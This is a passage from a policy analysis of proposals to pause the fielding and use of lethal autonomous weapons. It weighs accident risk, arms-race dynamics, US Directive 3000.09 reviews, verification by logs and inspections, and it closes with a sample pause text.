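3. Time allows governments to test the software, train commanders and reach agreements with rivals.
4. Therefore, delay lowers the total risk.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a government might waste the time or a rival might exploit it. The argument also depends on the unstated assumptions that governments would learn something during the pause and that the pause would not create a bigger danger. Most of the disagreement is about these two assumptions.

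The premise about early errors is plausible but less certain than it sounds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* divides the life of a new technology into three periods. At first, users expect too much of the machine and stop looking for its mistakes. After some accidents, they trust it too little. Eventually, they learn from experience what to expect of it. The article places the greatest danger in the first period and cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In that experiment, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

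But the same article describes its three periods as notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a phase of inflated expectations. One of its examples of automation bias is the American Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, after it had been in service for nearly two decades. Errors are probably more likely whenever the software, the crew or the surroundings are new, which can happen at any point in a weapon's life. If users learn a machine's limits only through experience, a pause may just delay the period of overconfidence. Training could shorten that period, since the article reports that people who know little about AI are especially prone to trust it too much.

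### From a UN report to calls for a treaty

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, brought the idea of a pause to the United Nations as its special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) urged every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using lethal autonomous weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework for them. In the meantime, he wanted a panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations and ethics to propose such a framework within a year.

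Heyns based the case for a moratorium more on timing than on early errors. Nobody knows enough about a weapon's risks to write good rules before engineers develop it, but rules become hard to impose once armies own it and companies profit from it. Heyns pointed out that governments first used aeroplanes and drones in war only for surveillance and ruled out attacks, but changed their minds once they saw the advantage. A moratorium would prevent steps that are hard to reverse while governments worked out what they wanted.

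States first discussed these weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented the report, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The press statement, which Lawfare reproduced, called for a pause in "development and deployment". The report's own list leaves out development but includes testing. A pause on testing fits poorly with the argument people now make for a pause, because a government that stops testing cannot use the time to find faults in its software. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons banned developing or fielding them unless officials followed set procedures. Heyns described this as "a form of moratorium", though almost any approval process would count as a pause on that reading.

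The report also raised a moral objection. If it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, testing cannot make it right. People who believe this have no reason to settle for a pause, and many campaigners asked for a ban instead. In July 2015, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped launch the letter, tells the story in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

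Prominent appeals in 2026 mostly sought a treaty. In September, ministers and UN officials meeting in New York asked states to begin negotiating one at the CCW's November conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). When the conference opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any weapon whose functions and effects its users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. The ban on targeting people would be permanent, but the ban on unpredictable weapons would work more like a pause, because better testing and training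 could in principle take a weapon out of the banned category.

Some researchers doubt that governments are ready to negotiate limits. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find that safety research is falling behind military adoption, which seems like a reason to slow down. But they also think the time for AI arms control "may not be now", partly because the technology can change considerably during negotiations, and partly because inspectors cannot measure an AI system's behaviour as they can measure radiation from a warhead. They would start with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military research.

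### What a pause could cost

Rivals may not join a pause. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November conference. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and a two-year pause starting now would end at about the same time. Russia might conceivably observe a pause it had no part in drafting, but a government would be unwise to plan on it, and a Russian official could say much the same about the United States.

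This objection is strong against a pause that depends on everyone taking part, and weaker against a pause by one country. If half of the accidents would come from a country's own weapons, that country can avoid those by pausing, whatever its rival does. On its own, it cannot prevent the rival's accidents or keep the rival from gaining a military advantage.

One objection to a pause is that jamming can make remote control fail. Heyns acknowledged in 2013 that armies would want weapons that could keep fighting behind enemy lines after losing contact with their operators, and that delays in long-distance communications would put remotely controlled machines at a disadvantage against faster ones. Drone pilots in Ukraine now face loss of contact daily. However, a pause could exempt drones that only finish an attack on a target the pilot has already marked. The objection is strong where jamming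 is so dense that the pilot never sees a target to mark. An army there must use a machine that chooses its own targets, use something else such as artillery, or not attack.

Autonomy may also save lives. Robots can replace soldiers who might otherwise be killed at the front. A robot does not act out of panic or revenge, and because it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. Heyns set out these points fairly and also noted an argument that states would have to use autonomous weapons if they proved better than people at obeying the law of war. American and British diplomats have argued that automatic target identification can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. If they are right, a pause would mean more deaths in every year it lasts.

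Whether they are right depends on how armies use the weapons. Heyns thought a machine set only to return fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law. But he thought a machine might well fail to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes, and might also fail to recognise surrender. Russell adds that the precision argument assumes armies would use autonomous weapons about as often as piloted drones, and in similar settings. As a hypothetical example, if each strike killed half as many civilians but armies carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half.

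Armies may also tolerate more errors than is safe for civilians. Russell estimates that a weapon working 80% of the time is adequate by military standards, because an army can send three. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. But three weapons will produce three times as many failures as one on average, and some of the weapons that fail may hit the wrong target.

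Finally, militaries learn much about a weapon only by using it, because tests cannot reproduce everything an enemy will try. Delay can also cause casualties. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites research suggesting that the delay hurt their army's performance. It also warns that early accidents can turn officials against a technology altogether, so even people who want to field it quickly have reason to be careful.

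An army learns less from using an autonomous weapon when nobody can see what happened, as in the reported "Terminator" test. Heyns hoped that robots would leave a digital record of their actions, but a cheap attack drone with no transmitter destroys its record when it explodes. An army could learn much more from a drone that carried a dummy warhead and returned after its flight. It could run such flights during a pause on use, as long as the pause did not also cover testing.

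### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, adopted the opposite policy in January. In a memorandum titled the AI Acceleration Strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". He argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns fastest will win. He said the United States starts with advantages in computing power, private investment and two decades of data from military operations, but that commercial models are improving so quickly that a force using last year's version will be at a disadvantage. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI that does not do quite what its makers intend.

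The strategy covers much more than autonomous weapons, including office software and decision-support systems for planning campaigns, but several of its provisions would affect how quickly such weapons reach the field. Hegseth created seven "pace-setting projects". In one of them, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies work together to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI. Officials must report every month on how fast each project is moving. Suppliers must be able to deliver the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. The strategy lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute.

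Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so the board's power might extend to the review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons. The memorandum does not mention the directive, and it would be an overstatement to say that Hegseth has abolished the review, but he has changed the incentives around it. An official who delays a weapon to run another test now has to explain the delay, while the memorandum does not require an official who skips the test to explain why. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers of this kind "are now treated as operational risks".

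To advance this policy, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. He wants to establish it by October 2027 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that an army needs a system that can adapt quickly. Two months later, the team preparing the command issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

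Hegseth is right that fast feedback matters against an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks. His comparison of the two risks is much weaker, because the memorandum doesn't estimate either one. It also treats all AI alike. A bad answer from a planning tool may waste a few hours, but a weapon that misidentifies a target can kill someone before anyone corrects the error. Some of his reasons support waiting. If AI models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", a weapon that enters service in two years will have better software than one that enters service now, even if the army makes no progress of its own in the meantime.

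### A model of the race

Fear that a rival will develop a technology first can make both sides careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) explain how with a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in *AI & Society* in 2016. They were writing about the race to build the first very powerful AI, but designed the model to fit other technology races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

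Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

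Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

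With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 80% for five teams. If two teams are only half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), or if capability matters twice as much (*μ* = 2), the chance falls to zero. If two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 1 learn each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

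In that last case, where capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety, so a team far in front can be careful and still win. Hegseth asserts that the United States already leads in military AI. If it does, the model suggests that it can give up some of its lead to take precautions, which is the opposite of what he recommends.

The results depend on several assumptions that fit autonomous weapons imperfectly. The model assumes a single prize, which goes to the first team to finish. Drone development has no finish line, and an army that gets a good drone six months late still has a good drone, so the temptation to cut corners should be smaller than in the model. But the model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas every army with autonomous weapons can have an accident with them.

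The model also assumes that skipping precautions always makes a team faster. But some military testing is simply part of making a weapon hit the right target, and an army that skips it gets a weapon sooner but one that works badly. The assumption fits better for precautions meant to protect civilians or preserve stability, because a weapon can win battles without them.

In the model, enmity is the same for every team and never exceeds 1, so no team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. A government fighting for its survival might well prefer the disaster, and it would accept more risk than the model allows. The teams also choose only once, so they can't watch one another over the years, retaliate or make a deal, as real rivals can. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and making agreements as ways out of the race. The model gives a good reason to want a joint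 pause and explains why each side might be reluctant to go first, but a government can't use it to work out how dangerous the actual race is.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose autonomous weapons bring a 4% chance each year of a grave accident, such as a mistaken strike that starts a war. The chance of at least one such accident in ten years is then 34%, calculated in the same way as for the patrol boats.

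Suppose that all sides pause for two years, that no such accident can happen during the pause, and that testing and training halve the yearly chance afterwards. Eight years at 2% give a 15% chance of an accident over the same decade. If testing and training don't lower the yearly chance, eight years at 4% give 28%, which is below 34% only because the weapons are in use for eight years instead of ten. After ten years of use the chance would be 34% again, so the pause would only have postponed the risk.

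If only one side pauses, the result lies in between. Suppose each side accounts for half of the original 4% annual chance. During the pause, only the rival's 2% remains. Afterwards, the side that paused has cut its own share to 1%, so the total is 3% a year and the chance over the decade is 25%.

These estimates leave out the possibility that a pause would weaken deterrence and that a rival might take the opportunity to attack. The last column of the table shows how much the pause would have to raise the chance of an attack in each of its two years to cancel its benefit, assuming the attack would be as bad as the accident.

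| Invented case | Yearly chance of a grave accident | Chance over ten years | Added yearly chance of attack that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4% | 34% | – |
| Everyone pauses and halves the later chance | 0% for two years, then 2% | 15% | 12% |
| Everyone pauses and learns nothing | 0% for two years, then 4% | 28% | 4% |
| One side pauses and halves its own share | 2% for two years, then 3% | 25% | 6% |

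A useful joint pause would have to add 12 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack to cancel its own benefit. That threshold is very high, but it assumes that the attack would be no worse than an accident and that the added risk would end with the pause. A deliberate attack could be much worse, and if it were ten times as bad, an added chance of just under 1% a year would cancel the benefit of the joint pause, and about 0.4% a year would cancel the benefit of pausing alone. The harm to deterrence could also outlast the pause if the rival gained a lead that the other side never made up. In that case, an added chance of about 2.4% in every year of the decade would cancel the benefit of the useful joint pause, even if the attack were no worse than the accident.

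Learning from use could also reverse the choice. The first row uses a constant yearly chance of an accident, as if armies never got better at using the weapons. If two years of use halved that chance from 4% to 2%, fielding the weapons at once would lead to a 22% chance of an accident over the decade. A pause that cut the yearly chance only to 3% would lead to the same 22%, but the yearly chance at the end of the decade would be 3% instead of 2%. Any lives the weapons saved in battle would further strengthen the case for fielding them.

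How much deterrence a country would lose by pausing is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it will vary a great deal between countries. A country at peace that keeps its crewed forces, remotely piloted drones and ship defences loses little by holding back weapons that hunt for people or vehicles on their own. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A pause is a good bet for such a country if it funds serious testing in the meantime, quite possibly even if its rivals carry on. A country that is outnumbered and fighting under heavy jamming could lose much more by waiting, and it may reasonably decide to accept the risk of accidents.

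## Designing a pause and checking that it is kept

A government that decides to pause has to write down what will stop, which weapons the pause covers and when it ends. Public debate mostly skips these choices. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a "ban or bust" debate at the United Nations in which the only question is whether to negotiate a treaty. Blanchard and a colleague at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that officials are weighing many options, such as how restrictive the rules should be, whether they should be legally binding, and whether to introduce them all at once or in steps. A pause could take almost any of these forms. A very narrow pause would change nothing that armies do today, while a very broad one would stop navies from defending their ships.

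### Which activity stops

| Activity halted | What the halt costs | How visible a breach is |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work on safer software, and some civilian robotics | Almost invisible, since it happens on ordinary computers |
| Testing | The main benefit of waiting, which is finding faults | Satellites can see outdoor flights but not who chose the target |
| Production | Output from factories that also make piloted drones | Factories are visible, but the software is not |
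| Export | Sales, while the exporter's own army carries on | Fairly visible once the weapons turn up in a foreign war |
| Fielding | Units get the weapon, and practice with it, later | Low if the change is only software |
| Use | Little in peacetime, possibly a great deal in war | Highest, because attacks leave wreckage and witnesses |

A halt to research would be nearly impossible to verify. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones was a civilian product for robots, and much of the software that recognises a lorry for a traffic camera would also work on a drone. A halt to production would also be hard to verify, because piloted and autonomous drones may come off the same assembly line.

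A pause on use alone requires little sacrifice and is relatively easy to monitor, but it would let an army buy thousands of autonomous weapons, train with them and switch them on in the first hour of a war. If the pause also covers fielding, no unit has the weapon or knows how to use it, so an army that abandons the pause would need longer to put the weapon to use. The delay might be months for a new type of drone, but only days for a software upgrade to drones that units already have. Pausing both fielding and use, while allowing research and testing to continue, looks like the best compromise.

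That compromise depends on what counts as a test. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the second version of Directive 3000.09, defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". The distinction works well enough in peacetime, but in a war an army can call an attack an experiment. Ukrainian officials describe the Russian flights over Zaporizhzhia as tests, and the "Terminator" attack was supposedly one too. A pause should therefore define a test by where it happens, for example on a closed range with nobody within the weapon's reach.

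### Which weapons the pause covers

A pause on every autonomous weapon would switch off Phalanx, Trophy and Iron Dome. No navy would accept that, and it would do little for stability, since these weapons mostly shoot at missiles and rockets. Wallach (2017) supports a ban in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* but accepts exceptions for such defences. Any state that wants an exception would have to ensure the weapon is controllable and take responsibility for its use.

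At the other extreme, a pause could cover only weapons tied to nuclear forces. Wallach measures risk as the probability of an error multiplied by its consequences, so the same software fault matters far more on a nuclear-armed submarine than on a machine gun. This pause would be the easiest to agree, because hardly any government says it wants a machine that can launch a nuclear weapon. A US Senate committee put a prohibition on such machines into its draft defence bill in June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would still let AI help choose targets for nuclear weapons, and it would not restrict the conventional swarms that Laird worried about, which might destroy the air defences and command posts that a nuclear force depends on. The pause could also cover weapons that hunt nuclear forces, but a drone that can find a supply lorry can probably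 find a missile lorry too, so the rule would have to restrict missions and places rather than types of drone.

Many campaigners care most about weapons that target people. The moral argument for stopping these is clear, but a pause limited to them would leave out some weapons that kill people. It would not have covered the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because that drone was targeting propane tanks.

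The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a better combination in May 2021. It recommended that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The prohibitions would cover weapons designed or used to attack people, and weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, the Red Cross proposed a mixture of four kinds of limit:

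- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or air-defence radars;
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale;
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on human control, so that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

| Weapon | Pause on targeting people | Red Cross model |
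|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing at missiles | Not covered | Allowed, with a crew able to stop it |
| Sentry gun that selects people | Covered | Prohibited |
| Harpy hunting for radars | Not covered | Allowed within limits on area, time and nearby civilians, if someone can still stop it |
| Quadcopters set to attack anything in an area | Covered, at least when people are among the targets | Prohibited |
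| Drone seeking propane tanks in a city | Not covered | Fails the limits on targets and on nearby civilians |

The Red Cross wanted permanent rules in a treaty, but a government can use the same structure for a pause. The pause would halt the two kinds of autonomous weapon the Red Cross wanted to prohibit and apply its proposed limits to all others from the first day.

The word "sufficiently" is the weak point because, as Wallach notes, predictability comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. He would also rule out weapons that can alter their own programming, since anything they learn may change their behaviour and make earlier tests out of date. A pause could adopt that as a firm rule and cover any weapon that keeps learning after its tests. This rule is clearer than requiring predictability, although it misses badly tested weapons that never learn.

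A more practical objection is that nobody can supervise a drone once jamming has cut its radio link. Even if the pause exempts drones that are finishing an attack on a target a pilot has already marked, requiring human control would still handicap both Ukraine and Russia.

### How the pause ends

The simplest way to end a pause is on a fixed date. Everyone knows when it will end, and a government finds it easier to promise two years of restraint than an indefinite period. But the pause would end whether or not the weapons had improved. Manufacturers could stockpile weapons during the pause, including untested ones, and deliver them as soon as it ended.

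If the pause ends when the weapons are proven safe, manufacturers have a reason to test them. But it is hard to agree on what counts as proof and who judges it. A government that wants the weapons will favour a lenient test, and one that wants them gone can demand a test that no weapon will ever pass. If the parties cannot agree on the test before the pause begins, they will probably not agree later, when they know whose weapons are likely to fail.

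A third possibility is that the pause ends when a rival breaks it. This protects the party that keeps its word and gives the rival something to lose by cheating. It works badly if nobody can be sure whether a breach took place. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning drones that do everything on board, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements may use different standards, but a pause cannot depend on whether a rival has fielded such systems when one paper gives two answers.

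The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of wrecks examined. Suppose investigators examine 50 suspicious wrecks a year and wrongly judge one in 100 to be autonomous (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one false finding is about 39% in one year and 63% over two. If the pause ends only when a second team confirms the finding, and the two teams' mistakes are independent, the chance of ending it by mistake within two years is about 1%. In practice the chance would be higher, because two teams reading the same damaged chip may well make the same mistake.

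Governments also change their minds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the problems it raises also apply to a pause on autonomous weapons, though the paper is not about drones. A promise that is easy to keep today may become hard to keep once breaking it would bring a large advantage, and the people who made it may leave office. Leaders can make a promise politically harder to break by giving it publicly, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

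These difficulties favour combining a time limit with a test. The pause could expire after two years unless the parties renew it, and a type of weapon could be exempted earlier if it passed an agreed test. If one party were confirmed to have breached an obligation, the others could suspend that same obligation for a limited time without ending the whole arrangement. Early signs of failure would be growing stocks of weapons that nobody is allowed to field, more "experiments" near the front, and disputes over the test that begin only when a particular weapon is ready for it.

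### The American alternative, a review gate

A government may prefer to review each weapon, and let it enter service once officials approve it, rather than halt a whole class until a set date or until a condition is met. This review gate lets well-tested weapons into service and makes a named person responsible for each one. However, the officials work for the government that wants the weapon, and a rival cannot easily see how strict they are.

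The United States has had such a gate since 2012. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called its 2023 revision "not a major policy change".

The central rule of the Department of Defense directive is that a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate", so the phrase can cover both an officer who approves every shot and one who sets an area, a type of target and a time limit, then lets the weapon find and attack targets on its own.

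The directive's more specific requirements make the rule somewhat more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the machine will perform and how to switch them off. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify.

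Most autonomous weapons outside a list of exemptions also need two senior reviews. Each requires the approval of three people.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
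| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Faults | The design keeps them few and limits the damage | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
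| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ "substantially" from what the reviewers approved. Smaller software changes need only testing to check that critical safety features still work. The military has to decide which changes are substantial, and a team that updates its software every week has a strong incentive to call each change small.

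#### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, although they still need testing and a legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", which the directive defines as a particular formation or flotilla. The definition expressly excludes a type of tank or aircraft, in line with the UN chair's reading.

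The fourth exemption, which the 2012 version did not have, covers supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. It could cover the uncrewed patrol boat from the earlier example, which fires back at a rival's boat, as long as someone supervises it. The rival's boat counts as equipment, apparently even if it has a crew. So the three senior officials might never review the kind of weapon most likely to start an exchange of fire between two navies.

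The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or say when a waiver expires. It also does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed craft. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively. The group recommends limiting waivers and making reviews more open.

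The gate's biggest weakness as a means of reassurance is its secrecy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process. They were no more forthcoming by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The reviews may be rigorous, but outsiders cannot tell whether the gate is strict or approves everything. Congress has tried to find out more, and its defence act for 2026 includes a section on notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Notifying members of Congress may restrain officials, but it does little to reassure Beijing.

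#### The directive in late 2026

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required him to review it every year after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should therefore check for a newer version.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that let users monitor them and take corrective action. Whether speed or these safeguards prevail depends on the new directive's wording and on how officials apply it under a secretary who lists testing among possible blockers.

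A hurried rewrite could harm American forces. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in countries that host American bases. A host government might then close the bases or its airspace. An enemy who understood this could trick a badly tested weapon into hitting the wrong target, and Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that possibility.

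Congress may put some of the rules into law, which would make them harder to change than a directive that a secretary can rewrite in 90 days. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft would make the existing review process law, require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository for failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that the weapons work, although the proposed budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

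The planned Autonomous Warfare Command creates another gap. Vincent reports that its organisers planned to talk to Congress by 31 December about buying powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command bought its own drones, reviews would still be compulsory, but nobody there would have an explicit duty to request one.

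### Why counting weapons is not enough

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted and measured things. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Trained people on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard.

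No detector can distinguish a supervised drone from an autonomous one in this way. Wallach writes that the difference may be "a few lines of code or a switch", which an owner can remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. A software update could put a compliant fleet of 5,000 drones in breach of a pause overnight, without anyone moving them. Reading the software would help only partly, because targeting software often relies on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting such networks are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

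The targeting software can also run outside the drone. CSIS describes programs that combine reports from many sensors and assign drones to tasks, and it expects such programs eventually to choose targets and order strikes by themselves. It wants the American definition of an autonomous weapon to include them. CSIS is arguing for faster adoption, not a pause, but its point about the definition is sound. An inspector who opened a drone commanded by such a program would find no targeting software, only the ordinary radio through which a computer, rather than a pilot, had sent it orders.

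Physical evidence still has some value. A drone with no radio receiver cannot have been supervised in its final minutes, so the missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia were informative. Finding an antenna does not show that a drone was supervised, because the drone may not have used it. A missing antenna is also not enough to prove autonomy, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need a radio link either.

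### Logs, inspections and observed exercises

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks. A state would keep sealed evidence that a person had controlled each use of force, and produce it if someone challenged the attack.

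A modern version could work like this. When a pilot approves a strike, the control station saves the video, the pilot's identity, the command and the software version. A program then computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the record. The army keeps the record secret and sends only the hash to a neutral body, which timestamps it. If a rival later claims that the drone chose its own target, the army opens the record to inspectors, who compute the hash again. A match shows that nobody has edited the record since the army deposited the hash.

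The hash reveals almost nothing about the strike, which is the main attraction for a secretive military. But the scheme has serious gaps, since it cannot detect a false record that someone sealed at 14:02 or a strike that nobody logged. It also proves only that a pilot pressed a button, not that the pilot looked at the target first, so a pilot with automation bias would still produce a perfect log.

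Inspectors could open a random sample of records without waiting for a complaint. Suppose an army logs 1,000 strikes and ten of the records show a breach. Opening 100 records gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one breach, and opening 300 gives about a 97% chance. Each opened record would expose tactics and sensors, so armies would resist the larger sample. Sampling is better at catching carelessness than fraud, because a government that intends to cheat will not log its breaches honestly.

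Inspections after an incident would fill part of that gap. If inspectors find a wreck and a crater but the neutral body holds no hash for that strike, the owner would need to explain why. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia learned a great deal from wreckage, but they were lucky that the Russians had not encrypted the computer. The next version could encrypt its files or erase them on impact. Inspectors also need access to the site, which one of the warring parties usually controls. Even a good inspection takes days or weeks, so it may establish who broke the pause too late to calm the crisis that the strike caused.

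Observed exercises would let rivals watch how a weapon behaves before it is used in combat. An army could cut a drone's radio link in front of foreign officers and show that it breaks off its attack. CSIS recommends that the United States use its training exercises to gain experience with autonomy, and foreign officers could observe some of them. But the demonstrated drone may run different software from the drones in the depot. Inspectors could reduce that problem by comparing its software hash with those of drones they pick at random, although an army could still install an update after they left.

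Honest demonstrations have a military disadvantage. A rival who sees that the drone breaks off when it loses its link learns that jamming will stop it. This is probably the hardest problem in verification, because the behaviour that would reassure a rival is often behaviour the rival could exploit. Governments may accept that disadvantage for a border patrol boat in peacetime, but are unlikely to accept it for weapons they expect to need in a war.

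For now, these methods could expose a large or careless breach, especially one that left wreckage, but they could not reliably detect a small force of secretly converted drones. A government should therefore agree to a joint pause only if it could survive discovering that its rival had kept some such drones.

### A sample pause

The text below uses the Red Cross structure and the mixed ending. It is for two or more governments, but one government could adopt the first six clauses on its own.

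| Clause | Loophole |
|---|---|
| **1. What stops.** For two years, the parties will not field or use the weapons described in clause 2. Research, production and testing may continue. | A party can fill its warehouses and field everything on the day the pause ends. |
| **2. Weapons covered.** The pause covers autonomous weapons that target people, that go on learning after their tests, or whose effects their users cannot predict. | An army can list cars or fuel tanks as targets instead of the people next to them. "Predict" has no agreed threshold. |
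| **3. Command software.** A program that selects targets and orders attacks without human action counts as an autonomous weapon. | An officer who approves every suggestion unread keeps the program outside the pause. |
| **4. Defences.** Supervised weapons may shoot down incoming missiles, shells and drones to protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases. They may not automatically attack whoever fired. | A patrol aircraft can look like an incoming missile, and the clause does not prevent that mistake. |
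| **5. Other autonomous weapons.** These may attack only military equipment, away from civilians, within an area and time that a commander sets beforehand. A person must be able to stop them. If the link fails, they must break off unless a person has already chosen the target. | A commander can set an enormous area. "Away from civilians" gives no distance. |
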